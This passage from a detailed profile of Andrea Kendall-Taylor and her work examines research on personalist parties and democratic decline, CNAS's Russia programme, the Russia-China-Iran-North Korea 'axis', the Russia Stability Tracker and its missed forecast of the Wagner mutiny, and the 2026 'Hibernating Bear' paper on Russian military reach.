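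Senior politicians in an ordinary party expect their careers to continue after the leader leaves, which gives them a reason to resist a power grab. Politicians in a personalist party usually owe their positions to the leader, and the party has little organisation of its own to resist with. The authors found that leaders with personalist parties were more likely to succeed in removing limits on their power, and that democracy was more likely to fail under these leaders.

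Party elites also influence what voters will accept. Frantz said most people have little time to study constitutional law, so they look to politicians they trust to tell them whether something is wrong. Conservative politicians in Britain eventually turned against Boris Johnson, which signaled to their supporters that he had gone too far. When the leader of a personalist party packs the courts, his colleagues praise the reform, so their voters see it as normal politics.

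El Salvador fits the argument well. Nayib Bukele created his own party, Nuevas Ideas, built his following on social media and then removed one check on his power after another. Frantz counts the country as authoritarian from 2024.

The same case shows why cause and effect are hard to separate. Salvadorans were fed up with severe crime and with the two parties that had dominated politics for decades. That anger could have led them both to support a new party built around one man and to tolerate his attacks on democratic institutions. Ambitious leaders may also prefer to found parties that can't restrain them. Scoring the party before the leader takes office keeps his conduct in power from affecting the score, but it doesn't solve either problem.

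France is an exception. Emmanuel Macron founded his own party, whose original initials matched his, but French democracy has stayed much the same. Frantz suggested that this was because he gave senior posts to qualified people instead of loyalists and relatives. That may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact, and it implies that a personalist party is dangerous only if the leader also chooses to fill it with people who depend on him.

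### The Republican Party

The authors applied their argument to the United States from the start. CNAS's *New Book on The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024) lists Donald Trump among the book's cases. In a *Politico* article that Political Wire quoted, the authors wrote that the ruling party's elite is the most important defence against an elected leader who undermines democracy. They said the danger was especially acute where a leader dominates the party, "as is now the case in the Republican Party".

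Trump does not fit their measure well. The Republican Party dates from 1854, and he neither founded it nor controlled its nominations before he first ran for president. The case against the party rests largely on how it changed after he took office, which their scoring method is designed to exclude. They could avoid the problem by scoring the party again just before his second term, but their data end in 2020.

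Frantz's main evidence is the party's response to the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. She said Republican leaders "one by one" backed the claim that Democrats had stolen the election. Her account leaves out the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump and the seven senators who voted to convict him. Their later careers still support her point about incentives. Only two of the ten House members won re-election in 2022, and the others retired or lost their primaries.

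Some Republicans had rejected such comparisons long before the book appeared. At the 2019 hearing, Devin Nunes, the committee's senior Republican, warned against "spurious comparisons" between democracies and authoritarian governments, which he said trivialised the suffering of people under real dictatorships. The book makes a narrower argument than the one he objected to, since a party can fail to restrain its leader in a country that is still a democracy. Academic discussion of the book was still at an early stage in March 2026, when the journal *Party Politics* published a two-page *Book Review* (2026).

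## Russia and the Transatlantic Security Program, 2018 to 2026

Kendall-Taylor has run the Transatlantic Security Program since she joined CNAS in 2018. The program studies how the United States and Europe should deal with Russia, and also covers NATO, China's role in Europe and threats to democracy. Drawing on her research on dictators, she often explains Russia's actions abroad in terms of what helps Putin stay in office.

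Kendall-Taylor's programme at CNAS tries to persuade policymakers partly through its Transatlantic Forum on Russia, which holds working groups and symposiums for American and European experts. The forum also publishes policy briefs, including one on sanctions published as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine. She reaches a wider audience through *Brussels Sprouts*, a podcast she hosts with her CNAS colleague Jim Townsend. Jens Stoltenberg, then head of NATO, was a guest for its fifth anniversary.

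In March 2019, Kendall-Taylor testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress through hearings and an annual report. USCC staff drew on that hearing for *An Uneasy Entente* (2019), but also on other witnesses and on officials, so it is unclear how much came from her. That May, Kendall-Taylor (2019) told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that Washington had to put China first and needed close relations with Europe to compete with it. She also testified to a House Oversight subcommittee on February 16, 2022, eight days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

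Some of the programme's funders have a direct interest in how Washington sees Russia. Ministries or embassies of eight European countries, including all three Baltic states, helped pay for its 2023 work on the stability of Putin's rule, as did Canada's defence department and BP America. CNAS names its donors and says that it keeps sole editorial control and does not lobby. There is no sign that the donors influenced the findings, though such funding can affect which questions a programme takes up.

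Kendall-Taylor's outside roles included an adjunct professorship at Georgetown by March 2019, according to USCC's *Dr. Andrea Kendall-Taylor*. By February 2025, USCC also listed her as a CNN national security analyst and a Distinguished Practitioner in Grand Strategy at Yale. Neither role appears in her 2022 biography from the U.S. House of Representatives, so she may have taken them up between 2022 and 2025.

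She is also a senior adviser at WestExec, a consultancy that was publicising her press appearances by 2021. The biography the commission published in 2025 omits this role. It was relevant to readers of her testimony because a consultancy's clients can have a stake in the policies its advisers recommend.

### A brief return to government

In January 2021, The Moscow Times (2021) identified Kendall-Taylor as the incoming senior director for Russia and Central Asia on the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. The same article suggested that many of Biden's appointees overstated how much Russia's domestic politics explained its behaviour abroad.

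She took the job but was back at CNAS by late May 2021. WestExec's *Andrea Kendall-Taylor interviewed in Voice of America podcast* (2021) quotes a *Foreign Policy* passage saying that she had "briefly served" in the post. Minaev, who studied the council's Russia staff for a Russian academic journal, also lists her, along with Eric Green, as having held the post. Her later official biographies omit it. She spent at most four months in the White House, so she probably had little influence on Biden's Russia policy from the inside.

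### Russia and China

When Kendall-Taylor left government, many analysts expected Russia and China to keep each other at a distance. Leon Aron of the American Enterprise Institute pointed to historic mistrust, unequal economies and armies, and quarrels over foreign policy. Kendall-Taylor and Shullman disagreed with him in *A Russian-Chinese Partnership Is a Threat to U.S. Interests*.

She gave her reasons in her March 2019 statement to the commission, CNAS's *An Emerging China-Russia Axis?* (2019). Putin and Xi both cared most about staying in power and saw the United States as a threat to their rule. American sanctions on Russia and tariffs on China, which she thought justified, gave them another reason to work together. Xi had also gathered so much power that his regime was coming to resemble Putin's, and she cited research finding that similar regimes cooperate more.

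Meanwhile, the obstacles to closer ties between Russia and China were shrinking. Moscow worried less about the security of its far east, and the two governments were going ahead with long-delayed border projects. She expected old hostility between the two peoples to last, but noted that both leaders could use their control of the media to soften it. In surveys, 69 percent of Russians already viewed China favourably.

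Kendall-Taylor thought a formal military alliance between Russia and China was unlikely, but she expected their partnership to become one of America's biggest foreign policy problems of the coming decade. She argued that Russia's brazen approach and China's patient one could do more damage together than separately.

This forecast has held up well, since Russia and China have grown much closer without forming an alliance. But the invasion of Ukraine caused much of this by cutting Russia off from the West, so the outcome doesn't show that the forces she listed in 2019 would have been enough to bring the two countries this close.

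### The axis of upheaval

In April 2024, Kendall-Taylor and Richard Fontaine, who heads CNAS, extended the argument to Iran and North Korea in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Axis of Upheaval". She returned to the commission with the argument in February 2025. Her statement, CNAS's *China's Role in the Axis of Autocracy* (2025), defined the axis as a group of dissatisfied states that all want to overturn American leadership and the rules that go with it. She predicted that their cooperation would be deeper and last longer than many policymakers assumed.

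Russia, China, Iran and North Korea strengthen one another mainly by trading for what they lack, which in Russia's case was weapons and parts for its war. Russia had fired more than 8,000 drones at Ukraine, most of them Iranian, and a 2023 deal with Tehran let it build the same type at home. North Korea sent more than 2.5 million rounds of ammunition, and by 2024 its missiles made up nearly a third of Russia's ballistic missile launches. North Korea then sent 12,000 soldiers. China supplied machine tools and more than half of Russia's imported computer chips, and chip imports were back at their pre-war level despite Western sanctions.

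Russia gives military technology as part of what it offers in return, and Kendall-Taylor was just as worried about that. American officials said in 2024 that Moscow had given China technology to make its submarines quieter. Iran received aircraft and air defences. North Korea learned how its missiles perform in war and may have had Russian help with a satellite launch.

Kendall-Taylor also argued that powerful friends make leaders bolder, citing Kim Jong Un, who dropped North Korea's policy of peaceful unification with the South. She saw no direct link between Russian support and the Hamas attack of October 2023, but thought that support probably made Iran more willing to activate its proxies afterwards.

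The word "axis" was already in dispute. The commission called her panel "Is There an Axis of Autocracies?", according to USCC's *An Axis of Autocracy?* (2025). The Diplomat's *Is There an Axis of Autocracy?* (2025), an article on the same hearing, argued that the four countries have only "a set of transactional relationships". Kendall-Taylor defended the word by citing Mussolini, who first used it in 1936 to mean an axis around which other states could collaborate. She thought that was a fair description of the four.

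How long the ties last matters more than whether they are transactional. An artillery shell does the same damage whatever the supplier's motive, but a supplier interested only in the deal may stop when the terms no longer suit it. Nearly all the military exchanges she described involve Russia, and much less passes between countries such as Iran and North Korea. That looks more like a set of suppliers to one war than a four-way partnership, and some of the trade could shrink when the war ends.

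Events since the hearing have strengthened the sceptics' case. Kendall-Taylor had said that Russian equipment would complicate an American or Israeli attack on Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026, and Russia did very little to help Iran either time. She had not claimed that the four countries would fight for one another, and North Korea did send troops to fight for Russia. But the Iranian case suggests that the partners may offer little help when it would be risky and they have more urgent priorities elsewhere.

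The USCC kept the word "axis" in the title of *Axis of Autocracy*, a chapter of its November 2025 annual report. The commission concluded that closer ties were making the four countries better able to challenge the United States, both individually and together. This was close to Kendall-Taylor's view, though the commission had chosen "axis" for the hearing's title before she spoke.

### The Russia Stability Tracker

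A year after the invasion, Kendall-Taylor's programme convened a group of experts to judge how the war was affecting Putin's hold on power. The group published its first assessment, CNAS's *The Russia Stability Tracker* (2023), that February. Frantz is a member of the group, and other members have included Daniel Treisman of UCLA and Timothy Frye of Columbia University.

The group chose ten "pillars" that keep Putin in office. For each one, they judge whether it is getting stronger or weaker, and whether it currently supports or erodes his position. They assess Putin's own position, not the wider regime's. They want to warn policymakers if the risk of his removal rises, but the 2023 editions gave no probabilities, which makes them hard to score for accuracy.

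In February 2023, seven factors helped keep Putin in power. The experts considered the lack of any alternative to him the most important, because unhappy insiders cannot defect if there is nobody to defect to. Repression and loyal security services also helped him, as did the departure of hundreds of thousands of Russians, many of them the most likely to protest. Elite unity, the economy and the army's tradition of staying out of politics still supported him, but all three were weakening.

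CNAS published the next edition on June 20, with nearly the same ratings. The experts wrote that Yevgeny Prigozhin, head of the Wagner mercenary group, was "still not a threat to Putin". Three days later Prigozhin launched a mutiny. His men took over a military headquarters in Rostov and set off for Moscow before he called them back.

In November, CNAS acknowledged that the group had not predicted the mutiny. The group had seen some of what led to it. The June edition mentioned Prigozhin's refusal to put his fighters under contract to the defence ministry by July 1, and one expert had read his outbursts as a sign that he was losing a power struggle. But the group did not consider that losing might lead him to take up arms.

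The experts' ratings of Putin's stability improved after the mutiny. They now counted the army as supporting it, which left only the elite and the economy as eroding pillars. This is odd, because one of the experts, Brian Taylor of Syracuse University, wrote that key parts of the military and security apparatus "seemed paralyzed" during the mutiny. Prigozhin's death in a plane crash in August may explain the change. The group thought the Kremlin had probably arranged the crash. Kendall-Taylor saw the death as a warning to other challengers, though she added that things look stable "until suddenly they are not". Sam Greene of the Center for European Policy Analysis found the evidence that the affair had weakened Putin just as strong as the evidence that it had strengthened him.

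The main forecast in all three editions, that Putin would keep power in the near term, was correct. However, most dictators in power one year are still in power the next, so such a forecast is usually right. In June 2023, Kendall-Taylor warned more specifically that Putin "could face a perfect storm heading into 2024", with military setbacks, economic hardship and a presidential election coming at the same time. This did not happen. Russian defences held back Ukraine's counteroffensive, and the official result in March 2024 gave Putin a record 87 percent of the vote.

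She also argued that being at war made Putin safer. She and Frantz had found that since World War II only 7 percent of personalist dictators lost power during an interstate war that began while they were in office. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long those wars lasted, because many such wars end within a year, and a 7 percent risk over one year would not be especially low. Leaders may also be more willing to start a war when they already feel secure, in which case the war doesn't explain their survival.

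Writing about the war in *Foreign Affairs*, Kendall-Taylor and the military analyst Michael Kofman said that Putin was "more committed than ever". The Nation (2025) quoted them in an article calling for more attention to Russia's weaknesses. The war was still going on in late 2026, as they would have expected, and those weaknesses had become more apparent.

In CNAS's *The Russia Stability Tracker*, published on September 29, 2026, the tracker's experts agreed that Putin and his regime still had a firm grip on power, but they were less certain about Russia's domestic stability.

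Other analysts had been moving in the same direction. In December 2025, experts surveyed for Clingendael's *Assessing the strength and stability of the Russian regime* (2025) rated the regime's stability at 7.3 out of 10. By May 2026, OSW's *Rising tensions within Russia's ruling elite* (2026) described growing discontent among politicians and business leaders, a widening budget deficit and falling public support. Pertsev (2026) went further in August and wrote of an "unprecedented crisis" in Putin's system of rule before the September parliamentary elections.

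Few of these analysts expect the regime to fall soon. Russia Matters, a Harvard project, set out four scenarios for Russia up to 2030, according to Meduza's *‘Besieged Fortress’ or ‘New Tilsit’?* (2026). The regime survives in all four, though two of them threaten its stability. Stanovaya (2026), in *Putin’s Post-Election Reshuffle Advances Russian State Erosion*, likewise thinks the war is making the system more vulnerable to a future crisis. Their agreement gives the tracker's finding some support, but less than independent views would, because they follow much of the same news and read one another.

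### Hibernating Bear

Besides failing to help Iran, Russia stood by when Azerbaijan took full control of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 and did little to protect friendly governments in Syria and Venezuela. Some analysts concluded that the war in Ukraine had left Russia too weak to act. The Atlantic Council's *The Putin regime faces mounting pressure but is still far from collapse*, for example, treated the American raid in Venezuela as a sign of Moscow's declining reach.

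Kendall-Taylor, Peter Schroeder and Kate Johnston argue in CNAS's *Hibernating Bear* (2026) that Russia still has most of what it needs to send forces abroad, including transport aircraft, an ocean-going navy, long-range missiles and supply networks, but is less willing to take risks. In their view, Putin views everything in terms of the war in Ukraine and won't start a second major operation that could endanger it. They think Russia could still send a force about the size of its 2015 deployment to Syria, if it had access and met little resistance, and that it would probably step in to defend its interests in Belarus or the Arctic.

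It is hard to tell whether a country cannot intervene or chooses not to, because the result is the same. Some of the limits listed in the paper are also limits on capacity. Turkey has closed its straits to warships, which makes a large deployment in the eastern Mediterranean nearly impossible to sustain, and Russia has lost early-warning aircraft. The paper's example of Putin sending troops to Kazakhstan in early 2022 shows that he could spare a detachment while preparing to invade Ukraine, but not that he could do so after years of heavy losses.

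They expect Russia's reach to recover once the war ends, because its arms factories are already producing at a high rate and troops and commanders would be free for other tasks. The peace terms would affect how far it recovers. A weakened Ukraine with a compliant government would tie down fewer Russian soldiers, and if European countries failed to rearm, Moscow might use those forces in Europe.
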